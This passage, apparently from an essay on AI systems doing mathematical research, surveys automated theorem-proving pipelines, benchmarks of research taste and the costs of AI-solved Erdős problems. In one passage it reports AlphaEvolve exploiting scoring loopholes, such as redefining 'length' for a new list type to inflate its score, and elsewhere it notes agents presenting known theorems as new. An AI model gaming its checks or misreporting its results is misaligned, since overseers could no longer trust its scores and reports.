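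Bolzano then attempted every task once. Nobody gave it hints about particular problems, and the provers and verifier had no web search, code or other tools. Each run used one prover per round, so these experiments did not use the parallel search the system was built for. Another model-based process screened the results, and people assessed the promising ones.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Model and rounds | Promising | Solved | Yield |
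|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New preprints in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | GPT-5.5, 4 | 250 | about 90 | 5.6% |
| Papers accepted to STOC 2026 | 420 | GPT-5.5, 4 | 41 | 4 confirmed | 1.0% |
| Earlier FOCS, SODA and STOC papers | 900 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 | 57 | about 40 | 4.4% |
| Papers linked to the Midsummer Combinatorial Workshop | 880 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 | 137 | about 80 | 9.1% |
| Total | 3,800 | | 485 | about 214 | 5.6% |

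(STOC, FOCS and SODA are leading conferences in theoretical computer science.)

The yield for STOC 2026 is low mostly because Zámečník and colleagues counted its results more strictly. They included only results that they had checked carefully and that the original papers' authors had confirmed. For the other three collections, they estimated the number solved, partly by using a language model to assess whether each proof was substantially correct and answered the question. The team heard back from many of the source papers' authors and thinks the estimates are reasonable. Among the new preprints, about 36 percent of the promising results count as solved. At that rate, about 15 of the 41 promising STOC results would count as solved.

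The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Nobody systematically reviewed the 3,315 results that the screening didn't flag, so some correct answers may be among them. But a model that helps grade proofs may well miss errors another model made in writing them. The collections may also overlap, in which case some problems were counted twice. The yields don't show which collection was easiest, because the model and the number of rounds varied.

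Bolzano's 5.6 percent is hard to compare with Aletheia's 2 percent on the Erdős problems because Bolzano's result came from a newer model, the problems came from different sources, and specialists have not checked most of Bolzano's answers as carefully.

The four confirmed results answer real questions from good papers. In one, on optimisation, Bolzano constructed a polynomial of degree four in two variables, with rational coefficients and a bowl-shaped graph, that is zero or negative at exactly one point. The coordinates of that point can't both be written as fractions, so an algorithm can't always use a pair of fractions to prove that such a polynomial is zero or negative somewhere.

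Another result compares two ways of computing with matrices. Given m pairs of bits, the task is to decide whether both bits of some pair are 1. A monotone span program can do this with 2m rows, but Bolzano proved that the kind of monotone rank program studied needs exactly m·2ᵐ. For ten pairs, that is 20 rows against 10,240. The other two results are an algorithm that detects a hidden dense block in a stream of data using very little memory, and a lower bound on the depth of quantum circuits that join or split certain entangled states. For the polynomial and the quantum circuits, the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the main idea but not the full proof.

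### Half an hour on a Ramsey number

AutoMath, a program by Jeremy Kalfus, does more of the choosing than Bolzano does. It keeps a queue of candidate problems, a ledger of its work and a registry of the problems it has attempted, with a folder of files for each attempt. In a typical run, it fills the queue, picks one or more problems, works on them and passes apparent successes to separate stages that check them. The queue and the registry determine what it works on next, so no person has to choose.

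*An Automated Proof That R(B₈, B₁₀) = 37* (Kalfus and Lidický, 2026) reports the result of one AutoMath run that took about 30 minutes, including the choice of problem. AutoMath ran mainly on GPT-5.4 through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The problem is to find R(B₈, B₁₀), the smallest number N such that any network on N points either contains a B₈ or has a B₁₀ among its missing links. Here Bₜ is a "book", which consists of t triangles that all share one edge, like pages along a spine. Earlier work had narrowed the answer to 37 or 38, which makes it easy to see why a program would choose this problem. The lower bound came from a paper Bernard Lidický had co-written, and the upper bound went back to Rousseau and Sheehan in 1978.

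To prove that the answer is 37, suppose there is a network on 37 points that avoids both books. Two joined points then have at most 7 common neighbours, because an eighth would complete a B₈. Similarly, for any two points that aren't joined, at most 9 other points are joined to neither of them.

These limits cap the number of triangles. Let e be the number of links. There are 666 pairs of points, so 666 − e links are missing. Adding up the limits over all pairs counts each triangle three times, so the number of triangles, plus the number of triples with no links at all, is at most

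7e/3 + 9(666 − e)/3.

The same total can be calculated exactly from each point's number of neighbours. Of the 7,770 triples, each one that is neither a triangle nor empty has exactly two points that are joined to just one of the other two. A point with d neighbours is one of these two points in d(36 − d) triples. The total is therefore 7,770 minus half the sum of d(36 − d) over all points, a formula known as Goodman's identity.

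Putting the limit and the identity together gives a condition on the numbers of neighbours:

Σ (106d − 3d²) ≥ 34,632.

For whole numbers d, 106d − 3d² is at most 936, with equality only at d = 18. Since 37 × 936 = 34,632, the condition can hold only if every point has exactly 18 neighbours. The other bounds must also hold with equality, so every joined pair must have exactly 7 common neighbours, and every unjoined pair must have exactly 9 points joined to neither.

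That also determines how many neighbours an unjoined pair has in common. If the number is c, then 36 − c of the other 35 points are joined to at least one of the two, and the remaining c − 1 are joined to neither. Since c − 1 is 9, c is 10. A network this uniform is called strongly regular, and the last step is to show that no strongly regular network has these numbers.

Let A be the network's adjacency matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if points i and j are joined and a 0 otherwise. One of its eigenvalues is 18. The counts of common neighbours imply that each of the other 36 satisfies x² + 3x − 8 = 0, so each is (−3 + √41)/2 or (−3 − √41)/2. Because A contains only whole numbers, these two irrational values must occur equally often, 18 times each, so the 36 eigenvalues add up to 18 × (−3) = −54. But all the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is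 0 for A because no point is joined to itself. The 36 eigenvalues would therefore have to add up to −18, which is a contradiction, so the network doesn't exist.

AutoMath found the whole argument, and Kalfus and Lidický rewrote the proof for human readers. AutoMath also tried to formalise the proof in Lean but failed. When Kalfus, Lidický and others tried again with AI, the systems often formalised only the last step and assumed the reduction to a strongly regular network, which is most of the argument. Kalfus and Lidický eventually got a complete version from GPT-5.5 Pro, and they credit Konstantin Slutsky with invaluable help. Slutsky also pointed out that known conditions rule out a strongly regular network with these numbers, so they could have cited those conditions instead of proving the final step.

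*Book Ramsey numbers via algebraic constructions* (Dai and Lin, 2026) uses the same method to prove that R(Bₙ₋₂, Bₙ) is at most 4n − 3 for every n ≥ 3 except 6. AutoMath's theorem is the case n = 10. In general, the equation for the eigenvalues is x² + 3x − (n − 2) = 0. For n = 6 its solutions are the whole numbers 1 and −4, which don't have to occur equally often, so the contradiction does not arise. The bound fails in that case, since R(B₄, B₆) is 22. Together with known lower bounds, the theorem gives the exact values for n = 7, 9, 12, 13, 15 and 16. Dai and Lin also use a construction of their own to get exact values for infinitely many n.

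The software had picked one entry in a table and filled it in correctly. A mathematician who saw that proof would naturally ask which other entries it settles. A program could check this too, but AutoMath's queue holds separate problems, and a solved problem leaves the queue.

### A queue for Banach spaces

The third system is the automatic pipeline that Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva built before they asked specialists for harder problems. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* describes it in unusual detail.

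One system for collecting open problems starts with a script that searches the source files of papers for phrases such as "Question", "we ask" and "we do not know". These phrases only mark passages for an agent to read, because the question is often answered on the next page, or is an old problem quoted in order to report its solution. Other systems collect more broadly. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a large collection of research problems, was built by instructing an agent to extract every explicit and implicit open question, including those already labelled as solved.

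The script then ranks the papers, favouring those that use the field's vocabulary, state explicit questions or conjectures, and refer to central work. It also considers where a paper appeared and where its authors work. The Acuavivas call this triage, not a measure of importance. They wanted serious questions specific enough for an agent to attempt without help. The main run used a queue of 1,433 papers, divided into twenty lanes so that several agents could work at once.

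Each agent is a Codex session that begins by reading a protocol file. It picks a paper from its lane and checks a shared record, the run memory, for earlier attempts at the question. Then it reads the passage and decides whether to look for a proof, a counterexample, a special case or an existing answer. Afterwards it writes either a "packet" for people to inspect or a note about what failed, and updates the run memory.

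Of the three systems, this one stores an objective in the most detail. The queue supplies the targets, and the run memory keeps agents from repeating one another's work. The protocol file also ranks results, with complete proofs and counterexamples first and substantial partial results second. An agent that starts with an empty context can read these files and continue a project that has been running for weeks. It is harder to say whether that gives the system a goal of its own.

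By the time of the paper, the agents had produced 709 packets that were not yet in human review:

| Type of packet | Number |
|---|---|
| Full solution | 126 |
| Counterexample | 102 |
| Partial result | 211 |
| Result that depends on an unproved step | 14 |
| Answer stated in another paper | 140 |
| Answer that follows from a known theorem | 116 |

More than a third of the packets record that the answer already existed. The agents also reported 18 possible gaps in published proofs or earlier packets, but nobody has confirmed these gaps.

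Of another 41 packets that had been through human review, the Acuavivas verified 31 and rejected 10. This rate is encouraging, but it probably overstates the quality of the remaining packets because people chose which ones to review. A verified packet may also contain only a partial result, so 31 is not the number of problems solved.

### A twist in Hilbert space

One of the selected results answers a question from a 2017 paper by Bruno Braga. The question concerns a map that sends one infinite-dimensional space into a pair of others and distorts large distances by at most a constant factor. Braga asked whether one of the map's two components must do the same on its own, at least on some infinite-dimensional subspace.

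The pipeline's answer is no. Its counterexample sends each vector x in Hilbert space to the pair (cos θ · x, sin θ · x), where the angle θ depends only on the length of x. As the length grows, θ moves back and forth between 0 and 90 degrees. Because θ changes very slowly, with the logarithm of the length, the map never shrinks a distance by more than a factor of √2 or stretches it by more than a factor of 1 + π/4.

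At certain lengths, however, θ is exactly 90 degrees and the first component is zero, so it sends a vector of that length and its opposite to the same point. These two vectors can be arbitrarily far apart. At other lengths θ is 0, and the second component fails in the same way. Every line through the origin contains vectors of all these lengths, so neither component works on any subspace.

This construction is neat and takes about a page to check. The other printed results are also short. One gives a pair of metric spaces, requested in an earlier paper, which shows that two notions of embedding differ. Another partly answers the question of whether the unit ball of every infinite-dimensional Banach space has a self-map that moves every point, moves some points by arbitrarily little, and stays well behaved under repetition. The pipeline found such a map for every space that splits into two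 infinite-dimensional pieces, but left the question open for other spaces.

The specialists' problems were mostly harder, and proposers such as Beanland could explain what each answer was for. The Acuavivas say that the questions their pipeline was built to find are often not central to a field, though answering them can still tidy up the literature. They chose the printed examples arbitrarily, so the unprinted packets may contain something deeper, but someone would have to read them to find out.

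A person who ranks problems can ask directly whether an answer would matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes in *About FrontierMath* how it did this for a public set of open problems. Working mathematicians proposed problems that had resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board judged whether each was notable enough, with "moderately interesting" as the minimum. The Banach ranker can't make this judgement, but it can look for signs of judgements that people have already made, such as references to central work. Bolzano's team similarly relied on other people's taste when they gave it papers that the reviewers of a top conference had accepted.

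### Which jobs did the software take over?

| Job | Bolzano's automated runs | AutoMath | Banach pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | Authors of the papers | Earlier mathematicians | Authors of the papers |
| Harvesting it | Agents | Software | A script, then agents |
| Ranking it | Nobody: every task got one run | Software | A script ranked papers, agents chose targets |
| Choosing how to attack it | Software | Software | Agents |
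| Final judgement of the answer | People, with models as screeners | People | People |

Software did nearly all the work of collecting problems and most of the work of ranking them, although the most prolific of the three systems did not rank individual problems. When each attempt takes few enough resources, it is easier to try every problem than to choose among them. Somebody then has to rank the answers instead, deciding which of several hundred to read first.

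People had posed all the questions. They also decided what the whole project was for, a part of the objective that no row of the table shows. The Acuavivas chose the field. They rewrote the protocol in response to agents' mistakes, for example adding separate categories for known answers after agents had written up old theorems as new. When the results were better than they had expected, they widened the project and began asking specialists for harder problems. The pipeline's files contained no instruction for agents to consider such a change.

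Kalfus and Lidický accurately describe AutoMath as a system that can run without a human choosing each problem. But somebody still chose the overall goal of closing small gaps in published mathematics.

### Who reads the answers?

When software can attempt problems with little effort, people first have to check that each problem is stated correctly, because an agent may leave out an assumption when it restates one. Bolzano's later checks therefore return to the original paper and treat the extracted version only as a hint. Its team observed missing assumptions, proofs of weaker statements, invalid arguments and rediscoveries. Returning to the paper helps with the first two, but it wouldn't have helped with Erdős's Problem 75, where the source contained the mistake.

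Someone who knows the field has to judge the answers. Gowers had Rajagopal to judge his results, but a system that collects open questions from thousands of papers produces answers in areas its owners don't know. Zámečník and colleagues say their expertise doesn't cover all the relevant fields, so they sent their results to the people who had asked the questions. This is sensible, because those people know what they meant and have the most reason to care. Some of them plan to include the answers in revised versions of their papers. But anyone who ends a paper with a list of open questions may now receive unrequested proofs to check.

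The Acuavivas worry that this burden will fall on referees, who already have too much to read. They want authors to check and rewrite AI-generated arguments before submitting them, and any public collection of such arguments to label unverified ones clearly. They also think credit for a result should go to the people who formulated the question and those who verify, correct and explain the answer.

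There is no shortage of questions. After the main run, the Acuavivas extended their search to 34,890 papers in functional analysis published since 2000, and the script marked 42,483 passages in 15,666 of them. Their first 1,433 papers led to 750 packets, of which they have reviewed 41 so far. If the 15,666 papers produced packets at the same rate, there would be about 8,000, many of them outside the part of the field that the Acuavivas know best.

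## Can AI judge which questions are worth asking?

The Banach space pipeline ranked papers by signs that people already thought their subject important. A system with its own research objective would have to judge importance itself. *TastyBench* (Parv Mahajan and two co-authors, 2025) divides research taste into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste covers choosing problems and noticing when an odd result deserves attention, while tactical taste covers designing experiments and interpreting the results. Models are now very good at the tactical part when they get quick feedback. There is less evidence on the strategic part, and most of it is less favourable.

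### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured tactical taste on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the task and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 (a chip for training AI) and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing or five days have passed. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the Researcher's own programming skill doesn't affect the comparison.

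Twenty-four human experts did the Researcher's job under the same limits. At least two worked on each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The experts first had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results vary greatly between tasks, but even its lower end is above the best human attempts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123.

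The final results, regardless of computing time, improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' official submissions by novelty, and it found no components new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Of those, 72 percent combined known components, 20 percent tuned a known recipe, and 8 percent changed a component. So the test mainly rewards sensible choices among known techniques.

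The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, they first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

People set all eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they did not measure how well a model picks problems and that this skill may be improving more slowly.

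### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing strategic taste by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals in the original collection, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

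At first, when a researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues from the other pair of researchers shared that preference 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. The final test includes only strong-confidence preferences where the two scores differed by at least two points, and it uses no proposal in more than ten pairs. For the remaining 92 pairs of proposals, Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would give the expected answer 77 percent of the time.

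The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent. None of the others clearly beat chance, and the lowest scored about 41 percent. Fable 5 scored only 48 percent at its lowest reasoning setting, so longer reasoning did help it. With only 92 pairs, guessing could easily produce a score several points above or below 50 percent, so the lowest score doesn't necessarily mean that the model tends to choose bad proposals.

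Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question. Some errors occurred when two proposals answered the same question, because the models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' judgments, in some cases moving their stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

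### Feedback and agreement

Claude Opus 5 slightly outdid the best expert attempts on four of the TasteVal tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12, but did not clearly beat chance on TASTE. The most obvious explanation is feedback. Testing a bad idea in TasteVal takes a few hours of computing and produces a number that helps the Researcher choose the next idea, whereas in TASTE the model gives one opinion and learns nothing from it. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the test's creators similarly distinguished taste in settings where results are easy to verify from taste in settings where they are hard to verify.

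Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote those four tasks so that the Researcher neither saw its scores nor knew how the scoring worked. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores. If the drop is real, feedback accounts for much of the models' skill, but far from all of it.

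Both models dealt with this by making their own tests. Opus 5 often built one from public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden data. This works when a researcher knows roughly what success would look like. A test of whether a problem matters is much harder to make, because the evidence may take years to arrive and may depend on what other people do with the answer.

The two tests also differ in what counts as correct. Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals, so the correct answer is the one a researcher preferred. A model's disagreement may reflect poor judgement or something the researcher missed. Baig and colleagues examined why the researchers disagreed with one another. In 23 percent of cases they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In 21 percent they differed over a proposal's importance, tractability or novelty,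 or over how to weigh these against one another. Running the research could settle many disagreements of the first kind but might settle none of the second, because two people can agree about what a project will find and still disagree about whether to do it.

### Guessing a field's next papers

Another standard is published research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They measured how closely the proposals resembled papers published in the same areas in 2026, and how closely those papers resembled one another. On average, the proposals reached 26 percent of the human papers' level of resemblance in the literature they cited and 18 percent in their ideas.

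Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a field is working on, and that their main weakness is turning a direction into a concrete approach. The following figures come from one of the four areas, research on automating research itself. For each part of an idea, they give the percentage of 2026 papers matched by other 2026 papers and by two models' proposals. The models received one research topic for each proposal.

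| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 19.1 | 38.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 5.3 | 14.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 3.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

These numbers only partly support the conclusion. The models cover a field's directions if a direction means a broad label for a task or method. A specific problem is much narrower, and DeepSeek's proposals shared a problem with about 3 in 100 papers, while other human papers did so with 19 in 100. The weakness therefore seems to begin with the choice of problem, before the choice of approach. Each model wrote only 300 proposals per setting, compared with more than a thousand human papers in this area, but writing as many proposals as there were papers closed little of the gap.

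A model's proposals can also resemble work in the field without being good. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, yet human reviewers rated its proposals by far the worst. The eleven reviewers read 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing the source. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the papers' chance of success at 71 on average and the proposals' at 50, although they thought the two were almost equally well presented. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, at 47, which counts against the idea that models were finding good directions that people had overlooked.

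However, the comparison unfairly favored the human papers, because the researchers had already tried their ideas and presumably dropped or changed those that failed, while the proposals were untested. Reviewers also guessed that 86 percent of the proposals came from AI, which may have affected their scores. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. Even so, reviewers rated DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals slightly above the human papers for soundness and well above them for contribution.

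### Conjectures to order

Mathematics offers excellent feedback on proofs but poor feedback on which questions are worth asking. For example, Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't check whether the theorem was worth proving.

People find it hard to write down how they judge which questions are worth asking. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) aims to test AI on the most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems still open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, picked 68 by hand. He chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and expects that every other mathematician would have chosen differently. Seven of the 68 are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and Bloom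 admits a bias towards his favourite topics.

Language models can partly imitate human judgments of which mathematics problems are interesting. In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues compared models' ratings of problems with ratings from crowdsourced participants and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many models broadly agreed with the human ratings, but most did not reproduce the spread of human opinion, and their reasons for finding a problem interesting matched people's only weakly. A model that matches the average rating could still be a poor guide for a particular mathematician, whose best problems may be ones that others find dull. Rating an existing problem is also easier than coming up with a new one.

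Two groups in 2026 tried to have AI come up with questions worth asking. *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops a conjecture together with part of an argument for or against it. The paper calls each piece of argument a mechanism, and the system records what the mechanism requires, what it proves and what is still missing.

Their example comes from optimisation. Suppose a method takes a step from some point, and you replace one ingredient of the method with a similar one. Let s be the length of the new step and d the distance between the places where the old and new steps end. If the old ingredient's curvature is at least μ and the two curvatures differ by at most ε, comparing the equations for the two endpoints gives

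μd² ≤ εsd, and therefore d ≤ (ε/μ)s.

So similar ingredients lead to similar steps. But the curvature assumptions hold only in a certain region, and nothing yet shows that both steps end inside it. The system records this as the gap. Another mechanism might fill it, perhaps by showing that short enough steps stay in the region. If one to three precise gaps remain after the system has combined its mechanisms, the conjecture can go forward. Another agent then tries to prove or refute it without seeing the earlier reasoning, and the system sets aside any conjecture the agent appears to have solved.

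Long and colleagues gave 100 of the resulting conjectures to QED, an automated prover, for up to five hours each. QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. The researchers judged that 44 of the unresolved conjectures were properly stated but hard, while the other ten had missing assumptions, ambiguous wording or too little information for a prover to start from. So about nine in ten were usable as problems. This is a real achievement, since the loose wording of open questions had caused trouble for both Aletheia and Bolzano.

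But QED's results show whether a conjecture is precise and how hard it is, and a precise, hard question may still not be worth asking. For example, the question of whether the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is a seven is precise and far beyond current methods, but hardly anyone would care about the answer. The system has critics that assess research value, but they are also AI agents.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring importance. They chose 20 papers from after 2023 with substantial results and, for each, gave the system seven earlier papers on the same subject without the result. Its best conjecture scored an average of 69 out of 100 for resemblance to the real theorem, compared with 48 for a simpler system that drafted and revised. This suggests that the method helps a model turn a research direction into a good conjecture. But the target papers determined the direction, so people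 had already made the strategic choice. Some of the papers may also have been in the models' training data, although that could have helped the simpler system as well.

Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, had a much more ambitious goal, which was to find successors to the Riemann hypothesis. GPT Pro wrote 20 candidates, then scored each for how fundamental, novel and significant it was. All 20 passed three checks in Lean: each was a valid statement, no single theorem in the library settled it, and a standard automatic tactic could not prove it.

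The Lean checks provide almost no evidence of quality. The printed Lean statements contain labels where the mathematics should be. In one, anything with the label "C013.object_class" and a few similar labels also has the relation "C013.relation". An automatic tactic can't prove a claim about labels with no mathematical meaning, however trivial the intended idea. Two of the 20 candidates, a screening draft and a list of three directions, were not conjectures, but both passed.

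GPT Pro gave those two the lowest scores, 2 out of 10 in every category, so it could at least recognise an empty entry. Its highest scores, including a 9 for a conjecture about Yang–Mills theory in physics, are harder to interpret because the same model had written the candidates. Wong and colleagues say the candidates need further mathematical scrutiny. They also say the system is beginning to approximate a search for problems of "high taste", but their experiments don't support that claim.

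### Aims that form during the work

People often work out what they are asking as they go, but all these tests treat a question as something a researcher has before the work starts. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) observed eleven mathematicians working out their questions while using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly changing them and keeping versions that score well. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores each attempt. Over three months, the mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose themselves.

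They usually ran more than one experiment per problem. One mathematician's log shows a series of short runs with changes between them, followed by runs that lasted several days. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process intentmaking, which means discovering and refining what you want by seeing how the system responds to your last attempt to describe it.

One user wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) as possible. AlphaEvolve made little progress because the score counted only hyperplanes and so didn't distinguish near misses from attempts that were far off. The user suggested giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99 percent of them was a very different problem from slicing all of them. As a compromise, a member of the DeepMind team proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search explore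 partial solutions while still favouring complete ones.

Other revisions were necessary because the system exploited loopholes. In one case, it raised its score by creating a new kind of list for which "length" had a different meaning. Another user often found that an experiment that seemed to be going well relied on a loophole. After each such discovery, the mathematician had to specify more precisely what would count as a solution.

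This evidence has limits. The users typically started with a clear mathematical objective, and much of what they revised was how they explained it to AlphaEvolve. Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish experiments on the problem from experiments on the tool, and a system that interpreted instructions better would require fewer of the second kind. The researchers also work for the company that built AlphaEvolve. But some changes did concern the mathematics. Users let experiments run longer to see whether simpler solutions would appear, and they searched promising programs for ideas they could generalise and apply to other problems.

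AlphaEvolve also changed which questions the mathematicians tried. One participant said getting started was so easy that "I just think of something and I think 'well, let's try that'". Researchers need good taste before starting an attempt that takes months, but when an attempt takes an evening, they can rely partly on the results to judge whether the question is worth pursuing. Judging from results is closer to the skill at which models now outdo experts.

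### Will people's directions make the results worse?

Daniel Litt thinks that finding the right statement is often harder than proving it. The Gowers case is a small example, since ChatGPT found its replacement for the geometric series only after Rajagopal had asked for one. Choosing a new line of research is a bigger step of the same kind. Software has so far done little of this beyond repairing an existing conjecture, as Bolzano did.

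Fernando Borretti (2026) expects people to lose this role. His *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, written the day after OpenAI announced its ten solutions in August 2026, lists ways people console themselves about AI and mathematics. One is that people will still direct the AIs. Borretti replies that AIs will come to have better taste and intuition than people. Eventually, he thinks, a person who directs an AI will get worse results than one who just gives it a proof checker and pays the bill.

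This has already happened in places. On TasteVal's tasks, a lab would usually need more computing time if the best human expert chose the experiments than if Opus 5.5 did. In the unit distance problem, most experts would have told the model to look for a proof, but the conjecture was false. Both examples concern how to attack a question that someone had already chosen. Alpöge's choice of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence for human judgment, since he and Claude proved it when forecasters still thought a proof was years away.

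Litt and Borretti could both be right, because AI may learn to find good statements even if finding them is harder than proving them. Borretti thinks the best argument against his view is that training by trial and error works well where a computer can check the answer, but may do much less for judgements that nobody can formalise. The gap between the TasteVal and TASTE results is what we would expect if this argument is right. Borretti doubts that the obstacle will last, because thousands of very capable people and increasingly capable models are working on the problem with billions of dollars. He may be right, but someone would still have to find a training signal for good questions, and money alone doesn't provide one. Later use of a theorem is a possible signal, though it is slow and depends partly on fashion.

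Much also depends on what "worse results" means. Borretti expects other AIs to be the main users of new mathematics, and to apply it in science and then in engineering. If a theorem's value lies in these uses, a machine could in principle learn to predict that value better than any mathematician. But some questions matter because a particular person wants to know the answer, as the graph theorist did for her timetables. She would still have to tell a model what the paper was for, even if the model had excellent taste in questions.

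## How much research value does this division of labour yield?

If a model had settled the graph theorist's question overnight, she could have measured the benefit in four ways: the theorem itself, the cost of the computing, the hours of work it saved her, and how much better she understood her networks afterwards. Results often do well on one measure and poorly on another. A proof that costs a few dollars to produce can take weeks to check, and a theorem that everyone trusts can add nothing to specialists' understanding. Announcements of AI results mostly report theorems, so there is much less evidence on the other three measures.

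### What $20,000 buys

Terence Tao complained in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that people announce AI's successes but not its failures, and often don't disclose the cost of either. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős partly in response. They fixed the list of problems and the budget in advance and reported the outcome of every attempt.

Each of the 68 conjectures is stated in Lean, and a model must prove the statement or its negation. Five models had one attempt at each, with up to $300 of computing, 72 hours, an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

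A run of 68 attempts at $300 each costs $20,400, so Astra's two results cost about $10,000 each. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, and nearly all the rest of the money went to failed ones, but nobody could have known beforehand which attempts would succeed.

The figure is rough because it rests on only two successes. The model's true success rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 percent, which would put the cost per result between roughly $3,000 and $80,000. The test also used the wrong prices, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. It charged the model at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405. If you include that solution and count the failed attempts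 at their real cost ($545 to $572 each), the run cost about $37,000 and produced three results, at a little over $12,000 each.

Further spending yielded much less per dollar. Adamczewski and Bloom made more attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets, and ended up with five solved conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each. Of the 63 conjectures still unsolved, 56 had been tried between two and five times. Finding the easiest problems on the list therefore cost roughly $10,000, and another $10,000 would probably not have been enough to solve the next one.

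The solution that exceeded the price limit may be the most valuable of the five. It answers a question from 1931, when Erdős was 18, that he called "perhaps my first serious problem". He asked how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if all the set's subsets have different sums. The powers of 2 have this property, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 work for n = 4. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on the powers of 2 by more than a constant factor, however large n is. Astra disproved this by constructing sets whose largest member is as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like, for large enough n.

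Even $44,000 seems cheap for a result of that kind, since it is less than an American postdoc usually earns in a year and people had worked on this problem for decades without settling it. But the sum doesn't include the human work. Bloom chose the problems, reviewed 18 new Lean statements to make sure they expressed the intended problems, and wrote informal explanations of the five solutions.

### Three percent of what?

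Two conjectures out of 68 is just under 3 percent, about half the yield that Bolzano's team estimated for problems collected by software. This difference does not show that Bolzano is twice as good.

Most of Bloom's problems had received a great deal of attention, but perhaps nobody had seriously tried some of Bolzano's since the papers that posed them came out. The Erdős test also required proofs in Lean, while Bolzano's were in ordinary prose. A model in the Erdős test scored nothing if it found the right argument but ran out of money while putting it into Lean, which can easily happen when the argument uses a standard theorem that mathlib lacks. Bolzano's yield is partly a language model's estimate. The Erdős test therefore probably undercounts what its models can prove, and Bolzano's figure may be too high.

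Two systems can also have the same yield but produce results of very different value. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems then available in one public Lean collection. The agent settled nine, or 2.5 percent, which is close to Astra's rate. But the collection included variants and separate parts of problems, and the agent settled only four whole problems beyond dispute.

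Costs vary even more with the choice of problems. In the second First Proof test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers cost $117 in total and five passed, or about $23 per accepted proof. A result in the Erdős test cost more than 400 times as much. But the First Proof problems all had short human proofs, so they were of moderate difficulty.

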